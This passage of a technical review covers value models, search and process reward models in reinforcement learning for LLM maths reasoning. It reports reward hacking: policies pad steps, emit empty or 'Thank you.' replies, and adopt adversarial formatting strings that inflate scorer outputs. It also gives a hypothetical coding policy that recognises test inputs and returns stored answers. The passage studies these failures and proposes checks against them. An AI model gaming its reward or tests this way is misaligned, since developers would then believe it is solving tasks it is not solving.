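where π₀ is the policy before training. At β = 0.1, the best setting in their tests, a step that raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 has a target log-ratio of 1, so its probability should rise by a factor of 2.7. A step that lowers the chance from 0.5 to 0.2 should become about twenty times less likely. Once training is over, the policy answers questions on its own, without a search or a value model.

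The formula strictly requires "soft" values, which account for later guidance, but the search computes ordinary averages weighted by visits. The targets can therefore contradict each other. Suppose two steps are equally likely, with values of 0.6 and 0.4, and the value before them is 0.5. The formula would raise the better step's probability from 0.5 to 1.36, which is impossible, so training can only fit the targets approximately.

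It worked well anyway. Each of three rounds used 10,000 maths problems, with up to 80 search iterations per problem and up to five candidates per step. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Imitation" means training on correct solutions from the search trees, much as TS-LLM does.

| Model and test | Before training | Imitation | Step-level preferences | DVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 74.6 | 75.6 | 76.6 | 80.6 |
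| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 22.5 | 23.4 | 23.3 | 26.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 85.4 | 86.3 | 87.7 | 90.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 34.9 | 34.8 | 36.7 | 40.3 |

All the methods used the same trees in the first round, so DVO's lead probably comes from using more of the information in them. Training on values for whole responses did worse than training on values for steps, and replacing the tree's estimates with those of a trained value model also reduced accuracy. These results are evidence for using step values, but not for learning them with a separate network.

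These baselines all learn from stored solutions. GRPO is a harder test because it keeps generating new ones. The conference version of *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) reports results competitive with GRPO's and higher sample efficiency. Higher sample efficiency doesn't necessarily mean less computation overall, since building the trees also takes computation.

### When the search is exact

Learned values are the weak point in all these methods, but some problems don't need them. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) used logical proofs that the A\* algorithm can find exactly. They trained small Llama models to write out the algorithm's steps in plain English, then continued with reinforcement learning. On ProofWriter, a set of such proofs, a three-billion-parameter model's score rose from almost 0% to as much as 93.5%. The far larger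 DeepSeek-V3.2, given worked examples in its prompt, scored 79.6%.

In the reinforcement learning stage, however, a simple reward for a correct proof led to the highest accuracy. Rewards based on A*, which gave exact guidance about each step, led to fewer unnecessary steps but somewhat lower accuracy.

### APIVIS

Newer methods run the search during reinforcement learning, so the policy learns from searches run with its latest version. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds its trees from 256-token blocks, with at most about 64 blocks per response. Longer blocks made the search less likely to find a correct path. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a finished tree of agent runs, works back from the results to assign credit to each turn, and converts that credit into a training target.

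In October 2026, Liu, Wu and colleagues published *Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search* (2026), which introduces a method called APIVIS. Most of them work at Amazon. APIVIS adapts a search that Danihelka and colleagues designed for small budgets, where AlphaZero's own search can fail to improve the policy. A block ends at a blank line or at the end of the answer. At each point chosen for search, the program does the following:

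1. The policy writes four candidate blocks, and each gets a random bonus so that the choice isn't purely greedy.
2. The program spends the first half of its eight simulations on these candidates. In each simulation, the value model scores a prefix and the policy writes possible next blocks after it.
3. The program drops the two candidates with the lower scores.
4. It spends the remaining simulations on the other two, looking further ahead.
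5. It adds the better candidate and its best continuation to the response, and discards everything else.

The value model, which Wang and colleagues built for Value-Guided Search, stays frozen throughout training. It therefore predicts how often a small DeepSeek reasoning model would succeed, while the policy being trained is a Qwen3 model that changes with every update.

For each problem, the policy writes three responses directly and three with search, and GRPO compares all six. If only one response is right and it came from search, it gets an advantage of +2.24 and each of the others gets −0.45. The policy would have learned nothing from the three direct responses alone, since all of them were wrong. When searched responses are right more often than direct ones, training favours them on average, so the policy learns to imitate the search.

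APIVIS also trains the policy to imitate certain searched blocks directly, with a weight of 0.1. A block qualifies if the search estimates its value at more than 0.001 above either the value before the search or the value of the policy's direct candidate, even if the response turns out to be incorrect. In a check on 64 groups near the end of one run, 31 contained no correct response and so gave GRPO no training signal, but about a quarter of the responses in those groups still had qualifying blocks. In such groups the policy learns only from the value model's estimates, whose errors are probably far larger than 0.001.

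### What the theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that, with exact values, this kind of search can't make the rollouts worse on average. Given a list of candidates that the policy has written, picking one uniformly at random is the same as following the policy. Giving higher-value candidates at least as much weight as lower-value ones does at least as well on average. A response can include several searches, but none of them lowers the expected reward, so the whole response is also at least as good on average.

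With inexact values, the guarantee weakens. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, each search can lose up to 2ε. Suppose three candidates have true values of 0.54 and the fourth 0.50, and ε is 0.02. The value model could then score all four at 0.52, and the search might pick the worst one, which is 0.03 below the average. Over K searches, the most that the policy can lose is

2Kε

APIVIS allows up to ten searched blocks per response. At K = 10 and ε = 0.02, the bound on the possible loss is 2 × 10 × 0.02 = 0.4, so a policy that solves half of its problems is guaranteed to solve only 10% of them with search. The larger model's direct responses were right about 30% of the time during training, so the bound guarantees nothing for that model. Limiting the possible loss to one percentage point would require every estimate to be within 0.0005 of the true value. Even 0.02 is hard to achieve,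 since the 64 continuations that Ko and colleagues used to measure a single value give a standard error of up to 0.06.

This is a worst case, and actual searches did much better. In the larger model's training run, 35.1% of searched responses were right, compared with 29.7% of direct ones. For the smaller model, the figures were 23.5% and 17.2%. The theorem also applies only to the responses written with search. Only experiments can show whether training on those responses improves the policy.

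### Results and costs

Liu and colleagues trained the 1.7 and 4 billion parameter base versions of Qwen3 for 100 steps, then tested them without search. The table gives average accuracy in percent on MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench, and training time on eight GPUs. LATR branches its responses to make them more varied.

| Method | 1.7B model | 4B model | Hours, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
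| Before training | 18.22 | 18.97 | – |
| GRPO | 25.26 | 36.82 | 6.32 |
| LATR | 22.59 | 36.54 | 38.64 |
| TS-LLM | – | 36.15 | 40.16 |
| GRPO with AlphaZero-style search | 25.10 | 36.29 | 18.24 |
| APIVIS without the extra imitation | – | 39.32 | 19.19 |
| APIVIS | 27.79 | 40.02 | 20.06 |

APIVIS beat GRPO by 3.2 points with the larger model and 2.5 with the smaller one, and it led on all four tests at both sizes. No other search method, including TS-LLM, beat GRPO on average. Most of the gain came from the halving search, while the extra imitation added 0.7 points.

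Every result comes from a single training seed. Liu and colleagues did train the 4B model five more times, changing the search settings or leaving out the extra imitation. These runs and the main run scored between 39.2 and 40.1, whereas GRPO and the three other search methods scored between 36.1 and 36.9. Chance alone would be unlikely to separate the two groups like this. But only one run used plain GRPO. The researchers also picked each run's best checkpoint using just 35 problems, and they had fewer GRPO checkpoints to choose from because they checked GRPO every ten steps and the search runs every five.

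It is less clear that the value model's judgement caused the gain. Liu and colleagues tested how well the value model ranked candidate blocks at the start of the 35 validation problems. For the 1.7B policy, its top choice had a success rate 3.9 percentage points above the average candidate's. For the 4B policy at the end of training, the difference was zero, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to +2.9 points. The correlation between the value model's ranking and the true one was 0.146, which could be due to chance.

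This is consistent with the better results of searched responses during training. Their lead of 5.4 points came from an average of 3.9 searched blocks per response, or about 1.4 points per block, which is well within the interval. The value model may also have been more useful earlier, before training changed the policy. Freezing it avoids the unstable joint training that DeepSeek couldn't get to work, but it also means that the values aren't updated as the policy changes, as they are in AlphaZero. Liu and colleagues suggest using ranking tests like this one to decide when to retrain the value model.

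In another experiment, the program searched only where both the policy's prediction of the next token and the value model's prediction of the result were uncertain. It searched an average of 0.52 blocks per searched response instead of 3.91, yet the 4B model scored 39.98, almost exactly the same. At that average, at least 48% of the "searched" responses must have been ordinary samples. Perhaps a handful of decisions matter and the rest of the search is wasted, or perhaps something other than the search accounts for part of the gain.

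### Would GRPO catch up with the same compute?

APIVIS took 3.2 times as long to train as GRPO. In that time, GRPO could have generated roughly 19 responses per problem instead of six, or trained for about 300 steps instead of 100. Liu and colleagues didn't test either option, and they say their figures don't compare the methods at equal compute.

The omission matters because six responses make a small group. On a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, 74% of groups of six contain no correct answer, so only 26% give GRPO a training signal. With 19 responses per group, 62% do. If search raised the success rate on such a problem by 5.4 points, its average gain for the larger model, a group of three direct and three searched responses would give a signal 38% of the time. By this measure, extra samples would help considerably more than search.

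The calculation leaves out possible advantages of search, such as finding reasoning that the policy would rarely complete by itself. Larger groups also help less on easier problems, where six responses usually include both right and wrong answers. So GRPO might close the whole gap or only part of it. The version with fewer searches would be the fairest comparison, because it took only 1.9 times as long as GRPO. With that much time, GRPO could use groups of about 12, which would be useful 46% of the time on the same problem.

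## Finding out when the value model misleads

A value model can stop being useful without any visible change in its training scores. With APIVIS, only a separate ranking test revealed the problem. The harm from an error depends on what developers use the estimates for.

### High scores are partly luck

A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate tends to keep one whose score is well above its true value. Suppose 16 candidates all have a true value of 0.5, and the value model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of 16 such errors averages 1.77 standard deviations, so the winner's score averages about 0.68. With 256 candidates, the winner's score averages 0.78, but it still succeeds only half the time.

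If the candidates differ in true value, selecting the best-scoring one helps, but the gain is smaller than its lead in score. If the true values also have a standard deviation of 0.1, the best-scoring of 16 candidates has an average score of 0.75 and an average true value of 0.62, so half of its apparent lead over the average candidate is luck.

This is harmful when a program uses the highest score without correcting it, as APIVIS does when it decides which searched blocks to imitate. If four candidates were equally good and their scores had errors of 0.1, the highest-scoring one would exceed the 0.001 threshold by about 0.1 on average by chance.

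The value model's errors are also rarely independent. If it gives high scores to candidates that share a particular misreading of the problem, generating more candidates mostly adds more copies of that misreading.

### Search that falls behind repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the finished solutions, changes as the search budget grows. They ran a beam search over single reasoning steps with two seven-billion-parameter generators. At each step, the search generated eight candidates for every prefix it would keep. Of the two scorers, one was trained on the final results of complete solutions and the other on Math-Shepherd's step labels.

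On GSM8K, search with the step-label scorer led repeated sampling by more than 20 points when each method produced one solution. Search was behind by the time each had produced 16, and it trailed by about five points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with the other scorer at four solutions. The table shows search's lead in coverage, in percentage points, on MATH with the DeepSeekMath generator. Level 5 problems are the hardest.

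| Problems | Final-result scorer, 1 solution | Final-result scorer, 32 solutions | Step-label scorer, 1 solution | Step-label scorer, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with no Level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search therefore did worst on hard and unfamiliar problems, where developers most want it to help. This was despite a comparison that favored search, which generated roughly eight times as much text per finished solution.

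Search guided by a value model can outperform repeated sampling at small budgets but fall behind at larger ones. Suppose each ordinary sample solves a problem 10% of the time, and on a fifth of the problems the value model causes search to discard every prefix that could lead to a solution. Search can then solve at most 80% of the problems at any budget, while repeated sampling solves 34% with four samples, 81% with 16 and 97% with 32.

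Yu and colleagues traced 77% to 89% of failed searches with the final-result scorer to this kind of deletion, in which the generator had written at least one workable prefix but the search kept none. Writing more candidates while keeping the same number of prefixes didn't help, and sometimes reduced coverage.

Value-Guided Search kept its lead over a majority vote at 256 candidates, which seems to conflict with these results. But losing variety harms a vote less than it harms coverage, because a vote requires the right answer to be common, while coverage requires it only once. The harm also depends on the number of choices. If each round has a 2% chance of deleting every workable prefix, a search loses 6% of problems after three rounds and 45% after 30. Value-Guided Search chose between blocks at most three times, whereas the MATH searches could run to 30 steps.

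Yu and colleagues tried two fixes. The first picks candidates at random, giving those with higher scores a better chance. At the highest temperature they tried, a candidate scored 1 was only about 10% more likely to survive than one scored 0, so the scores had little effect on the choice. This method still kept a workable prefix more often than strict ranking did, by 6.1 percentage points on MATH and 11.2 on Level 5 problems not used in training. The second fix completes each candidate once and scores the full solution, which gained 1.7 and 2.5 points on the same two sets. All of these gains were measured over single rounds of selection, so the effect on final answers is unknown.

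### When the policy moves away from the training data

Guidance and further training both move the policy away from the text that the value model was trained on. They move it towards whatever the value model scores highly, so the text it generates contains more overrated prefixes than a random sample would.

Retraining on guided responses adds examples of those prefixes. Liu, Li and colleagues did this for dialogue and also ran a test that suggests why varied data matters. They trained one value model on responses from an ordinary Llama 3 chat model and another on responses from a version without safety training. They then used each value model to choose between blocks when users tried to trick the language model into harmful replies.

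| Model answering | No guidance | Value model from the ordinary model's text | Value model from the unrestricted model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama 3 | 92.9% safe | 96.1% | 97.5% |
| Unrestricted Llama 3 | 65.3% safe | 81.0% | 86.2% |

The value model that had seen more unsafe replies worked better even for the ordinary model. Liu, Li and colleagues think the unrestricted model's more varied responses gave that value model better training data. The test had only 200 prompts, so the gap of 1.4 points in the first row could be due to chance.

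Fresh rollouts can show whether a value model has drifted. An evaluator can take prefixes from the current policy, have the policy that the value model is supposed to predict finish each one, and compare the average estimate with the success rate. One continuation per prefix is enough to estimate the average error. With 200 prefixes the standard error is at most 0.5/√200, or about 0.035, so an overestimate of 0.1 would be detectable. Testing whether the value model ranks two continuations of the same prefix correctly takes many more rollouts.

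Comparing the value model's estimates on different sets of prefixes helps identify why they are too high. If the estimates are accurate on the original policy's text but too high on the current policy's, the policy has drifted and the value model needs retraining. If they are accurate over all the current candidates and too high only for the ones the search picked, the error comes from selection. Retraining won't remove that error completely, but the program can subtract the average excess from winning scores or select less strictly.

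### Scores that follow style

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how much scorers rely on a solution's appearance. They edited thousands of solutions and recorded the change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Skywork scorer is a value model because it predicts the chance of success, while the Qwen scorer looks for the first wrong step.

| Edit | Qwen, average change | Skywork, average change |
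|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |

Neither scorer cared much about wording or length. But Qwen's scores barely changed when it couldn't see the question, and Skywork's fell only slightly when a solution included a false assumption. (The paper's charts and averages don't fully agree about which scorer misses which error.)

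A value model that passes the style tests can still give high scores to flawed solutions. Tiwari and colleagues searched for text that would raise the scores of such solutions. Adding 100 tokens, mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore", raised the smallest Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92 on problems that the search hadn't used. The same attack raised the seven-billion-parameter Skywork model's average by only 0.06 and lowered Qwen's scores. Each average covers just eight solutions, but the difference between the two Skywork models is large. Tests based on rewording can't find these strings because ordinary rewording doesn't produce them.

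Length needs a separate check. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a model that earned a bonus for writing at least three lines of reasoning, which gave it a clear incentive to pad. On GSM8K, its correct answers averaged 6.5 lines and its wrong ones 5.5. Arithmetic appeared in 63% of the lines in correct answers, compared with 51% in wrong ones. Padding would probably not produce that pattern, but comparing the same figures before and after training would be a more direct test.

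### Baseline, bootstrapping and reward

The same wrong estimate does very different amounts of harm in different parts of training.

| Use of the estimate | Effect of an error | Effect of more rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Noisier updates that are right on average | The noise averages out |
| Bootstrapping | Updates that can point the wrong way | The bias remains unless the critic improves |
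| Reward | The policy learns whatever raises the score | The policy learns it more thoroughly |

With bootstrapping, the critic can still learn from final rewards. If the policy starts writing text that the critic overrates, those rollouts fail and the critic's next labels correct the overestimate. A frozen scorer that supplies the reward gets no such correction, because the policy is trained to score highly on it. Misleading scores also do more lasting damage in training than in search because, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues point out, a reward in training changes the model itself rather than steering a single answer.

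### Adding up scores or adding up differences

Developers who want to reward progress before the end can do so without changing what counts as the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how with potential-based reward shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and add this to the reward at each step:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

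Every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

A lecture by Klassen (2016), also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, explains the theorem with a bicycle. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. A designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle can earn a point per round trip indefinitely by riding back and forth. This happened in a 1998 experiment, where a simulated bicycle circled its starting point instead of riding to the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 at each position closer to the goal, a move forward still earns 2 points but a move back loses 4. A round trip then loses 2 points, as it did under the original rewards.

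Reasoning steps can form the same kind of loop. Suppose a prefix has an estimated value of 0.5. The model restates the problem, which raises the estimate to 0.6, then writes that it will start again, which lowers the estimate back to 0.5. The estimate repeats even though the text keeps growing.

| Times round the loop | Sum of raw scores | Sum of changes in value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 11 | 0 |
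| 100 | 110 | 0 |

If a right answer gets a reward of 1, a policy trained on the value model's raw scores gets far more reward by looping than by solving the problem. If it is trained on changes in value instead, the changes cancel, so padding adds no reward.

The potential has to be zero once the answer is finished. Otherwise the changes add up to the final estimate minus the first one, and the policy earns more for endings that the scorer likes. With a final potential of zero and γ = 1, the rewards from any prefix s onwards add up to

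R − Φ(s)

This is the advantage that results from using Φ as a baseline, which is the safest use of a value model. Shaping with a value model is therefore equivalent to that use when λ = 1. If λ is lower, the shaped rewards are the residuals in GAE, and errors in Φ can bias the update as they usually do in GAE. The theorem is about which policies are best, so a bad potential can still make training slow to find them.

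### Policies that exploit step scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed padding when they used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on maths, adding raw step scores to the reward for a right answer. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model wrote many tiny steps, some of them a single word or an emoji, and received a total reward of 146. Its accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the data, whereas training on final answers alone raised it to 30.6%.

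They tried two repairs. "Clip" subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so a step can lose reward but never earn any. "Delta" rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. With both, accuracy reached 31.4%, which is 0.9 points higher than when only final answers were rewarded, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Delta looks like potential-based shaping but subtracts in the opposite direction. Its rewards from step k onwards add up to step k's own score, which isn't a valid baseline because it depends on what the policy wrote in that step. Over the whole response, the policy gets a bonus for a first step that the scorer rates highly. Padding can't increase that bonus, which explains why training became stable, but Delta doesn't have the 1999 guarantee for potential-based shaping.

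*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum with a minimum. Its method, PURE, values a response by its worst step, so extra steps can't raise the value. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on summed scores, the run collapsed at training step 25 because the model learned to write high-scoring preparatory thoughts without ever solving the problem. With the minimum, training stayed stable for over 200 steps. The model averaged 49.3% on five maths benchmarks, against 48.3% for training on final answers, and the scorer-based runs needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

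The minimum only delayed the exploitation. Around step 270, the scorer's rewards rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The model had begun to write replies such as "Thank you." or to write nothing at all. The scorer processes text from left to right, so it could not detect that no solution would follow and rated the harmless opening highly.

Tiwari and colleagues found a similar failure when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems using only scores as the reward. With the Qwen scorer, they also combined the step scores by taking the minimum. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model always wrote a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. Taking the minimum favours fewer steps because each step is another chance of a low score, whereas summing the scores rewards extra steps.

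With the small Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never passed 4%. To see what the model had learned, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 before training, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. They attribute the rest to content, but with accuracy this low, better mathematics can't explain most of it. The test was harsh, because a model this small solves almost no AIME problems and could gain little reward from correct solutions.

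The problem also occurs in models that refine a whole text at once instead of writing it from left to right. *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (2025) reports that scores in such models rose steadily without better results.

The most promising fix is to base part of the reward on known correct answers. When Cheng and colleagues supplied these for 800 of their 8,000 problems, training stayed stable and average accuracy reached 53.3%. That was five points higher than with a reward based on final answers alone, but nearly all of the gain came from one test, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60%. On the other four tests, the gain averaged 0.6 points. With two other base models, the mixed reward led by about three to four points.

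Other fixes give the true result priority over the scorer's output. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists a method for code, Posterior-GRPO, that makes the reward for reasoning depend on the result of running the program. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives a correct answer the full reward regardless of its step scores, and deducts 0.3 from wrong answers that the scorer flags as circular. A policy that exploits the scorer's errors may therefore escape the penalty too. Yang, Jiang and colleagues warn that every term added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

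### Faults in the reward itself

A value model predicts the reward, including the reward's mistakes. Suppose a programming task gives a reward of 1 if the code passes a set of visible tests. A half-finished program that tries to solve the task has a 40% chance of passing. If the policy instead starts to write code that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers, the chance rises to 95%. A perfect value model gives the start of the cheat an advantage of 0.55. Because it assigns that credit to the tokens where the cheat begins, the policy may learn to cheat faster than under GRPO. Tests of calibration and ranking would miss this problem, since the value estimates are correct.

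Mathematics has a milder version of this problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that rewarding only the final answer encourages models to guess and verify, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a derivation and giving up gets none. This is a conjecture that has not been tested in training in the paper.

Rewards can also fail when they come from simple rules rather than a learned scorer. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a reward that depended on length led a model to repeat itself on hard questions. Penalizing the repeated tokens worked better than penalizing the whole response. One of Cheng and colleagues' training runs collapsed within five updates after the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive responses as correct. When they gave such responses no reward, the model began repeating itself in ways their detector missed.

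### Checks and stopping points

The thresholds here are starting points, and developers should adjust them to the noise in their own tests.

1. **Check the reward first.** Read the 50 highest-valued rollouts and run code on tests that the policy has never been graded on. If a cheat earns full reward, stop training and fix the grader, because a better value model will only make the problem worse.

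2. **Compare estimates with fresh rollouts.** Use 200 prefixes from the current policy and another 200 that the search selected. If either average is more than 0.1 too high, stop using the scores as training targets until the value model has been retrained or corrected.

3. **Test the ranking within one problem.** Compare the value model's top choice with the average candidate from the same prefix. If the interval for the difference includes zero, collect more rollouts. If it still does, turn the search off.

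4. **Increase the search budget in stages.** At each stage, compare search with repeated sampling at equal computation, and include a search that picks blocks at random. Stop increasing the budget when search loses its lead, and drop the value model if random picks do as well.

5. **Edit solutions before trusting a scorer.** Rephrase them, pad them, remove the question and insert an error. If an error lowers the score no more than rephrasing does, don't use the scorer as a reward.

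6. **Try to break the scorer with a short training run.** Use its score as the only reward, on problems that the policy can sometimes solve and whose answers are known. If the score rises and accuracy doesn't, use the scorer only as a baseline.

7. **Keep true answers for at least a tenth of the training problems.** Plot accuracy on them beside the scorer's reward, along with response length, number of steps and repetition. If accuracy falls at two checks in a row while the reward rises, stop the run and return to the last checkpoint before they separated. Check every few updates, since a collapse can take as few as five.
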